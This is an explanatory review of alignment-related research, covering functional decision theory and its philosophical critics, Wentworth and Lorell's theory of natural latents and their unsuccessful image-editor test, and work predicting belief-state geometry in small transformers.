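MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises FDT as choosing the output of your decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor has something like a second calculator, a model of how the agent makes decisions. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her way of deciding led to "one box", and she imagines the prediction changing along with her action. She doesn't imagine termites changing, because they don't depend on how she decides.

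The formal rules for CDT and FDT look very similar:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximizes E[*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*]

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximizes E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *G* for a diagram of what depends on what, *x* for what the agent has observed, and *V* for the value of the outcome. The "do" operation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the diagram and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT, the agent sets her physical act, while in FDT she sets a variable for the output of her decision procedure, and both her act and the predictor's forecast are downstream of that variable.

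Functional decision theory lacks a method for constructing the diagram it relies on, which shows what would change if the agent's algorithm returned a different output. Logical induction left the same problem open. If a fixed algorithm returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operation that supposes a mathematical sentence to be true, but they admit that they don't know how to define this operation. They then assume that the agent already has the diagram. Nobody has a method like Pearl's for working out these diagrams from data, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

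They consider this a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. They point out that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that may well be impossible. But nobody knows yet whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent may have to suppose that she takes two boxes even after she has worked out that she will take one.

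### Acting after the prediction

FDT differs most from its rivals when the agent already knows how the prediction turned out. In an example from Derek Parfit, you are dying in a desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 when you arrive, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in the city, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, because you are already safe. If you know you will reason this way, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you to die. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver would probably rescue her.

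Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million in box B. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000 behind, because agents who would take it rarely see a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as the desert case, though many people would pay the driver and still take both boxes.

They also apply the theory to more ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

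MIRI is interested in these puzzles because of AI. Programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face many problems like Newcomb's when dealing with each other and with their programmers.

### What the journals did

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. The title comes from an old story in which Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will stay or flee to Aleppo, and his predictions are perfect. In the paper's version, your life is worth $1,000 to you and fleeing costs $1.

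A CDT agent can't settle on whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, Death is probably waiting in Damascus, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But once she leans towards fleeing, she expects Death in Aleppo and would rather stay. On one leading version of CDT, she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay, and the theory permits either choice. If she flees, she wastes a dollar and dies anyway. An FDT agent sees that Death will find her wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the dollar.

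*Cheating Death in Damascus* began as a workshop paper in 2017, and MIRI announced in November 2019 that the journal had accepted a revised version. The paper admits that a full statement of FDT would need a theory of counterpossibles and an account of when two algorithms are similar, and it leaves both for later. The journal evidently thought the idea was worth publishing with its main gap still open.

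Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper did worse. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and described his review in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz, who works on decision theory, thought the paper made a significant point but presented it badly. He objected that it confused what would happen if you took one box with what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. He also objected that it treated CDT and EDT as known failures, which their defenders deny, and didn't discuss close predecessors such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The public version cites a later article by Gauthier, but neither of those works.

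Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, but he says that wasn't why he found the paper unready. He is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. So the acceptance of one paper and the rejection of the other are evidence of the papers' quality, but not much evidence of whether philosophers believe the theory.

The other prominent critic is the philosopher William MacAskill. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he observed that many people in the rationality community (the online movement around the forum LessWrong, to which Yudkowsky belongs) took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. He wrote the critique as an informal post to help close that gap.

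Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024 or later), written for the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, examines the main gap in functional decision theory (FDT). Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but tries to help FDT's defenders. He cites posts by Schwarz and MacAskill for the main objections, which suggests that much of this debate takes place outside journals. Six posts from January 2020 to July 2026 link to MacAskill's critique and name FDT in their titles. At least three defend the theory, including *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). A hostile one, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), claims that virtually all the analytic philosophers who sympathise with the rationalists complain about the rationalists' philosophical errors, especially in decision theory. A few papers and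 posts can't establish what most decision theorists think of FDT, or how many have considered it.

### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a case he calls Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right, and her failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right.

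According to FDT, you should take Left. Viewed from before the prediction, a policy of taking Left saves you $100 in all but one of 10²⁴ cases. If you value your life at $10 million, the risk of death costs you an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. Paying the $100 would be the better policy only if you valued your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But you actually choose after the prediction, when you can see the bomb and can save your life for $100.

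MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you know for certain what situation you are in and what payoff each action will bring, you should choose the action with the highest payoff. FDT violates it in Bomb.

Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. He judges a policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, uses the same standard, and Demski considers it a clearer statement of the main idea. By this standard, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and then called the bet unreasonable.

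The comparison isn't exact, because the gambler has no decision left to make and the person in front of the bomb does. Defenders have a closer parallel, in which a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin where you win $2 or lose $1. You can refuse to pay if you lose, but she will pay your winnings only if she predicts that you would have paid your losses. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents a bet on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would keep the dollar after losing, so the predictor never pays them when they win. Following the principle therefore means missing out on that average gain, though it is much easier to accept losing a dollar for the sake of a good policy than burning to death for one.

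MacAskill tried to show that Demski's standard also fails in everyday life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argued that, judging by your earlier beliefs, you should still choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to eat whichever one you turned out to like. This seems right, so judging policies in advance doesn't require an agent to ignore what she learns. The standard gives unusual advice only when someone else's behaviour depends on what she would do in situations that may never arise.

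Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees no bomb in Left, it will take Left, so a bomb in the real box means the predictor made a mistake. Updateless decision theory then agrees that you should take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. If the simulation does see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would take Right, because the choice matters to her only if she is real. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world and gives no special weight to the copy that is "me". The commenter concluded that a version of the objection works for humans but may not matter for an AI, since its designers don't have to give it selfish values.

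### Which correlations count?

FDT's defenders need to say when a prediction depends on your decision procedure and when it merely correlates with your choice. MacAskill gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so a predictor could do better than chance using only your nationality. If she is right 60% of the time, the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. But her prediction seems merely to correlate with your choice, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

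Demski partly agrees. He thinks there is a clear intuition that FDT two-boxes more often than we would like, but he doubts that one-boxing is right against every weak predictor. He suggests that dependence can be partial. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children that affects how they choose. If you are one of them and you imagine deciding differently, you should imagine the rest of that 10% deciding differently too, which would slightly change the predictor's evidence.

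This bears on another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines gradually changing a physical process that affects both your choice and the contents of the box, until the process counts as a predictor. Some tiny change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski replies that every theory of expected value has such switching points, since a tiny change in value can make one option slightly better than another. That is a good reply if dependence comes in degrees, because the two options will be almost equally good at the switching point. But if dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change in the process could shift an option's estimated value by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and MacAskill's objection stands.

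He also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It is computing the negative of our answer if the sign means the same thing there as here, but it is doing the same sum as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. The physical object is the same in either case. If there is no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm, there may be no fact about what an FDT agent should do. Demski admits that this is a big challenge, but he thinks we need facts about computation for other reasons, such as to explain why some organisms suffer. He also suggests that the dependence could be partly subjective, as a Bayesian's starting probabilities are, though he concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse.

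### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's most technical objection is about counterpossibles. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, an agent who supposed that her algorithm returned a different output could conclude that box B was empty, or full, or contained a round square. He adds that the resulting probabilities might break the laws of probability. For example, an agent could remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

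Demski calls the difficulty "grave". He would consider it damning if any other approach could avoid it, but he thinks CDT faces it too. If physics is mathematical, supposing that a physical event had gone differently may also mean supposing a mathematical falsehood. He doesn't expect causal decision theorists to accept this readily, and they can reasonably answer that they usually suppose that some particular event was different, which people do every day without obvious trouble.

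Kocurek suggests that human beings can mostly avoid counterpossibles. If you have four coins in your pocket, you can ask what would be true if the number of coins in your pocket were five, but it makes no sense to ask what would be true if four were five. Similarly, you can ask what would happen if the algorithm you use were one that took two boxes, without supposing that your actual algorithm returns a different answer. Most people don't know what algorithm they use, so this is the natural way for them to ask the question. Kocurek argues that asking it this way still gives the answers FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem and in Damascus. Schwarz had made a similar suggestion in his post.

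The repair works well for a predictor who has studied you, because she would have studied a different person if you had been different. It is less clear that it covers two strangers on opposite sides of the universe who happen to run the same program, because if you had been different, the stranger would presumably have stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to cover such cases, which is one reason they talk about mathematical functions and not just character.

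The original problem also returns for an AI that can read its own source code, because such an agent may be certain which algorithm it runs and would then have to suppose that this algorithm behaves differently. Kocurek points to several existing theories of counterpossibles and recommends one in which the agent reinterprets the words in its supposition, so that it never has to imagine an impossible world. He argues that this also answers Schwarz's worry about probability. The theory is incomplete, though, and an agent would still have to decide which reinterpretations are reasonable. The problem is therefore still open for the agents MIRI cares about, even if philosophers may be able to avoid it for people.

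### Acts, policies and agents

Schwarz and MacAskill mostly ask which act is rational for someone already in the situation. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer who will keep a ruinous secret for a single payment of $1. It doesn't matter to Schwarz that people who refuse receive fewer threats, because you have already received one. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which way of deciding leaves agents best off overall. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

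MacAskill thinks we can answer both questions without a new decision theory. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a good player follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a causal decision theorist can judge both acts and characters by their effects. Paying the driver may then be an irrational act that comes from a character it is rational to have. Demski replies that the best character ought to follow the best policies, and the best policies ought to produce the best acts. He also points out that CDT and EDT agents would often choose to replace themselves with FDT agents before facing future problems of this kind, while an FDT agent would keep her theory. That is a serious objection to building a CDT agent, but it doesn't refute the view that the best agent to build will sometimes act irrationally.

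FDT's superiority is hard to establish even by its defenders' own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory wins everywhere, since someone could punish FDT agents for using FDT. They claim only that it does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. But they can't define fairness exactly. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would. An FDT agent always loses and others may win, even though the punishment depends only on actions. A causal decision theorist can also say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't control.

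Schwarz offers a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them, and your life is miserable. A commenter on his post replied that FDT does better because it makes your existence more likely. Schwarz could see no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better here. Who is right depends on whether we count people who might never have existed or compare only the lives of those who do.

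Schwarz also proposes changing what agents care about so that they resist blackmail. A proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay, so blackmailers will leave her alone. A CDT agent who cares about her twin will cooperate with her in a prisoner's dilemma. Defenders of FDT can object that different preferences make it a different problem, but an engineer who only wants an agent that does well can ignore that. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to become common as AI systems learn to predict each other.

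Some researchers have tried to compare theories by performance. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) makes FDT compete with other theories in an evolutionary simulation and argues that it also performs well on classical problems in game theory. Preston Greene has defended a "success-first" approach to decision theory, so some academics share MIRI's standard. But a simulation can only show which theory does best in the environment its designer chose. MacAskill adds that the best procedure to code into an AI would probably be messier than any of the three theories, because it would depend on the AI's computing power and on facts about its world.

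### How much the rejection counts

Part of the trouble was presentation, as Schwarz's report says. Demski concedes that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness exactly, even in a simple setting. When Soares wrote a defence of the same theory with Levinstein, an academic philosopher, a leading journal published it.

Philosophers' reactions to Bomb and to blackmail are weak evidence about whether FDT is a good design for an AI. They mostly show that these philosophers judge acts separately from the policies behind them, and someone who does that would reject FDT however well it was presented. A new theory is also unlikely to win wide acceptance quickly in this field, since philosophers still haven't agreed on whether to prefer CDT or EDT after about half a century.

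FDT lacks an account of what depends on an agent's algorithm, and this counts against it by MIRI's standard as well as the critics'. Until someone supplies one, FDT gives definite advice only when everyone already agrees about that dependence, which is why MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note. It has succeeded as a reframing to the extent that it identifies a question CDT and EDT answer badly, namely which correlations an agent should treat as under her control. Unlike the anonymous reviewer who praised logical induction, Schwarz and MacAskill published their reasons, so FDT's defenders know what they still have to supply.

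## Natural latents: a theory tested by building an image editor

Philosophers judged functional decision theory by arguing about imaginary cases. John Wentworth and David Lorell wanted a more practical test for natural latents, their theory of which concepts different minds can share. They tried to build an image editor based on the theory, so they could learn from its users whether the theory worked. The editor didn't work well, and they came to regret the project.

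### Do different minds share concepts?

Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan*, asks which structures in an environment would become concepts for a wide variety of systems that train or evolve there. He calls these natural abstractions. He studies them because the things people want, such as healthy trees and happy friends, are high-level concepts in their models of the world, not particular arrangements of quantum fields. If an AI has the same concepts, researchers could in principle find a suitable one inside it and redirect its planning towards that goal, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. This won't work if the AI's concepts are alien to us, or if we can't recognise them.

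Wentworth thinks researchers who study the insides of networks often guess in advance that the units representing concepts are single neurons, or directions in the network's activity. When they find that one unit responds to several unrelated things, many conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated. He thinks they chose the wrong units, and he wants a theory that would identify the right ones.

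Two models can make the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that minds nevertheless converge a good deal in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Engineers can successfully merge different neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

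In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) consider the evidence from networks more mixed. Different image networks often develop similar circuits, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned some human chess concepts. But when Chan and two other colleagues trained networks on problems from group theory, the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same design and the same order of training data.

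Wentworth's favourite example of a natural abstraction comes from a gas in a sealed box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion. If each collision makes the uncertainty ten times larger, an observer who starts out wrong by one part in 10²⁰ will know nothing useful about a molecule's direction after 20 collisions, which in ordinary air takes a few billionths of a second. Only the quantities that collisions can't change remain useful: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. From these three an observer can work out the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each speed, but can predict little more.

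This holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, points out that only a being with practically perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could do better. A slightly cleverer physicist wouldn't find another quantity that improved the prediction. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are natural in a similar way, though a forest is much messier than a box of gas.

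### The reviews of 2023

Wentworth tried to extend this idea beyond gases with his early theorems. His telephone theorem describes information passing along an endless chain in which each link depends only on the one before it. In his summary, all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. Two reviews in 2023 found that the theorems supported much less than he had claimed.

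Soares questioned Wentworth at length. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and ambition but thought Wentworth was overselling his results. Soares concentrated on a theorem that turned out to need infinitely many variables, and he couldn't find a version that held even approximately for a finite number. Another theorem showed that if a small summary of some data exists, the probabilities take a convenient mathematical form. Soares objected that this assumes a small summary exists without explaining why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he hadn't paid enough attention to it.

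Soares also gave an example from outside the theory of abstraction. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. For example, Alice might veto a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob might then veto a deal in which he loses $1 and Alice gains $3. They would each miss out on $2. Soares replied that if Alice and Bob were sensible, they would agree to accept both deals. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, and Soares gave him credit for that.

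Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out full proofs of two of the theorems and also concluded that the proofs fell short of the claims. They argued that most useful abstractions hold only over limited distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise, so we learn little about gears from a theorem about infinite distance. They also disputed Wentworth's statement that he had "basically proven" that a summary much smaller than the system captures whatever matters far away. The theorems didn't address the size of the summary. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited".

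He also accepted part of Soares's criticism. He said they had talked when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. He doubted that this fully explained their disagreement. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, didn't feel misled, because Wentworth had always said he had nothing robust to show yet.

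### Two conditions

Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell developed later in 2023, answer the objection about infinity. The theory works for finite systems and allows for approximation. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

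1. Mediation: once you know Λ, the two parts are independent. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

*H*(*A* | *B*) is the average uncertainty about *A* that remains when you know *B*, measured in bits. An unseen toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. In the approximate version, the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when you know only one of the parts, using whichever part leaves the most. The mediation error is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other when you know Λ.

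Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas. You can measure it in either region, and once you know it, you can learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one region from the motion of the molecules in the other.

A coin of unknown bias shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose we flip it 2,000 times and split the flips into two sets of 1,000.

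| Possible latent | Are the halves independent once you know it? | Can you work it out from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly |
| The more common side in the first half | No | Nearly always |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No |

If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each half will usually contain between 670 and 730 heads, so you can estimate the bias from either half to within about three percentage points. The bias is therefore approximately natural. Knowing only which side was more common leaves out too much. Even if you know it was heads, a first half with 900 heads should make you expect more heads in the second half than a first half with 510 would. The full record includes too much, because it contains details that the second half doesn't share.

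Many pairs of things have no natural latent. Suppose we flip the coin only twice and treat each flip as a part. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the two flips match two thirds of the time, so they aren't independent. The bias explains the connection, but you learn very little about the bias from one flip. Nothing you could determine with certainty from each flip alone would explain the connection either.

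### Translating between Alice and Bob

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that meets the first condition determines any latent that meets the second. Call them Λ and Λ′. If ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′, then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The proof is short when both errors are zero. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, but each determines Λ′. The values of Λ′ computed from the two parts are therefore independent and always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. So Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

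In the coin example, let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the more common side in the first half. The mediation error is zero. The first half determines Λ′, but the second half leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Λ′, almost all from nearly fair coins. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is correct but loose.

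The theorem about translation follows from this one. Alice and Bob each model the same two parts of the world. They make the same predictions about those parts, and each has a latent that makes the parts independent, but the latents may be very different. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half is the previous theorem, with Bob's latent as Λ and Alice's as Λ′. For the "only if" half, Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of each, she must be able to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. The result also holds approximately. For example, if Bob's latent has a mediation error of 0.01 bits and Alice's has a redundancy error of 0.02 bits, then Bob's leaves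 at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about hers.

This answers a narrower question than the one Wentworth began with. Bob's latent for a region of gas could be the exact state of every molecule in it. Alice's latent, temperature, is a function of that state, but Bob may never have calculated it or have any concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell do give a reason to expect minds to converge, though they present it as an intuition and have not proved it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, and can't store much information in between, will tend to keep just what it needs, which is the natural latent if there is one.

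Two of the objections that Chan, Lang and Jenner made to the earlier theory still apply. One is that a concept can be present in a mind as information but impossible to extract. For example, the output of an easily computed cryptographic function can contain all the information in the input, even though recovering the input is practically impossible. If Bob's latent stored the temperature in this form, Alice's latent would still be a function of his under the theorem.

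Their other objection is that the result depends on how you divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are either both about a metre to the left of a wall or both about a metre to the right. If the parts are the two positions, you can tell from either one which side the particles are on. But physicists can also divide the system into its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. That distance is about zero on either side, so you can't tell the side from it, and the redundancy disappears. The translation theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts. Scott Garrabrant made a similar complaint about Judea Pearl's theory of causes, which needs someone to supply the variables. Wentworth and Lorell give a milder example, in which the division affects only how good the guarantee is. The theorem's bound for 1,000 rolls of a die is much worse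 if you treat them as 1,000 separate parts than as two halves of 500.

Soares had guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. The theory partly answers him. For any pair of parts, two natural latents always determine each other, so Alice and Bob can't settle on rival ones. But the world contains an enormous number of such pairs, and the theorem doesn't predict which ones a mind will attend to.

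### The editor

Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that the theory had faced no major experimental test. Wentworth had started developing it to test whether natural abstractions exist, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. At the end of 2022 he reported that the theoretical work was going considerably faster than he had expected, and putting it into practice slightly slower. He said this could be a warning sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about much yet.

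Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms by then for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds, but he did not. He and another researcher had both tried and basically failed to calculate them in the Game of Life, the simulation that Garrabrant also used as an example. Another trial, on a network that generates images, had gone "quite well". Wentworth later explained that this was a small network trained on a standard set of handwritten digits, and that he had aimed to "move any stuff in any natural way at all".

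In *The Plan* (2023) he defended doing theory first. If engineers in 1600 had wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible, he argued, they should have studied materials and the physics of structures rather than just building taller and taller towers. But he also wanted to guard against fooling himself, so he and Lorell checked their ideas by talking through awkward cases, such as different ways of simulating a solid object, and then by coding small simulations. The next step was to apply the theory to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and to turn any success into a simple product that would get "proper market feedback".

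A product has an advantage over a panel of reviewers because customers don't have to understand the theory or sympathise with its aims. Wentworth and Lorell planned to find natural latents among the network's internal variables and let users change them. If the latents matched human concepts, changing one would feel like changing a recognisable thing in the picture. A user might, for example, move one person's head and leave the rest of the scene looking natural. If the changes felt arbitrary, Wentworth and Lorell would know something was wrong and could improve the theory.

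They spent three to four months on the editor in late 2023 and early 2024. They knew that putting a theory into practice usually takes many rounds of trial and error, even if the theory is basically right, so they tried to get through those rounds quickly by choosing the easiest and crudest method at every step. They hoped that crude methods might be enough, and that a failure would at least teach them something. Wentworth reported at the end of 2024 that the editor "did not work very well" and that they had learned little from it. They called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little.

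They probably learned so little because their methods were crude. If a careful implementation had failed, that would have been evidence against the theory, but a hasty one could fail for many reasons unrelated to natural latents. Success would also have been hard to interpret. Wentworth said other people had already built conceptually similar editors, so theirs would have supported the theory only if it worked better than editors built without it.

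He also said that the results were about as good as those from the network trained on digits. Similar results had encouraged him in 2022 but disappointed him two years later, because by then he was aiming for something much harder. Raising the target is reasonable when developing a tool, but it makes the two trials difficult to use as evidence about the theory. A clearer test would have set the target in advance, such as how often users should prefer the new editor's changes to those of an existing one.

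A reader reminded Wentworth of his warning sign and suggested that more theoretical results would not be much progress if the hard part was getting anything to work on deep learning. Wentworth answered that practice had since gone about as he expected. He was more worried that discoveries about today's networks would become irrelevant when the technology changed. That is a reason not to rely only on experiments with current networks, but it leaves open how he would find out if the theory was wrong.

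Other readers questioned the choice of images. Most researchers who look inside networks study language models, and one reader argued that text is much cleaner than a grid of coloured dots and corresponds more naturally to the concepts people use. Wentworth replied that this is the problem with text, because he wants to know how the world gets turned into concepts, and a writer has already done that. A pattern that links the word "dog" to the word "human" may reveal little about actual dogs and humans, whereas a pattern in photographs is closer to the physical things.

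After building the editor, he and Lorell went back to theory for several months. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow. If that worked, it could lead to a different product, a simulator that automatically selects which large-scale quantities to track. By the end of 2024 this had produced nothing notable, and they had begun another project with an image generator.

### What natural latents leave out

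*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's next annual update, describes natural latents as a foothold and reports that he and Lorell are now mainly looking for the next one. The theory helps to identify what information a high-level description should contain, but it helps much less with what form the description should take. For instance, Wentworth and Lorell would like to explain why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency charts, consist of boxes joined by lines.

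The theory also doesn't supply the laws that connect high-level quantities. A physicist might learn from it to keep track of a gas's energy, volume and number of molecules, but not that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. Going back from the summary to the details is also hard. An image editor would presumably need to do this, because after a user moves someone's head, the program has to fill in plausible pixels around it. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to efficiently generate even a small region of low-level detail from a high-level description.

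One commenter on the update thought natural latents didn't amount to much progress. He argued that Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, when he should study particular words and concepts closely and generalise slowly. He also doubted that the theory covers the concepts that matter most for alignment. Energy is a property of the gas, but "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. The translation theorem doesn't remove this doubt, because it applies to concepts that someone can recover from each of two parts of the world, and nobody has shown that human values are of this kind.

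Wentworth's larger goal is a theorem connecting natural abstractions in the world with structures inside any system that learns about it. Researchers could then train a network on some environment and look inside it to find which things in that environment are natural concepts. He calls this imagined instrument a pragmascope. Natural latents belong to the half of the project that studies the world. The other half would train networks of several designs on pictures or video of real things and look for common rules in how they represent what they learn. The update describes this half as much more open and suggests it will probably need singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn.

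## Predictions about trained networks: belief geometry, world models and learning coefficients

Wentworth and Lorell's editor was a poor test of natural latents partly because they hadn't set a target in advance. Some theories let researchers calculate a target before they look inside a trained system. They can use computational mechanics to predict the shape of a network's internal activity, and a recent theorem about agents to calculate how accurately an outsider can reconstruct what an agent has learned about its surroundings. Singular learning theory is less specific, but it gives researchers a number to track while a network trains.

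### The shape of a belief

Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with a probability of 90%, or moves to each of the other two with a probability of 5%. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state 85% of the time and is each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the letters should reason by Bayes' rule as follows:

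| Letters seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, then B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points for all possible strings of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. An ideal predictor has to keep track of these beliefs, according to computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

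Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the fractal in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it only to predict the next letter from up to ten preceding letters. A transformer's layers read from and add to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which here had 64 entries. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for a projection of these 64 numbers onto a plane that would put each string at its correct point in the triangle. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal.

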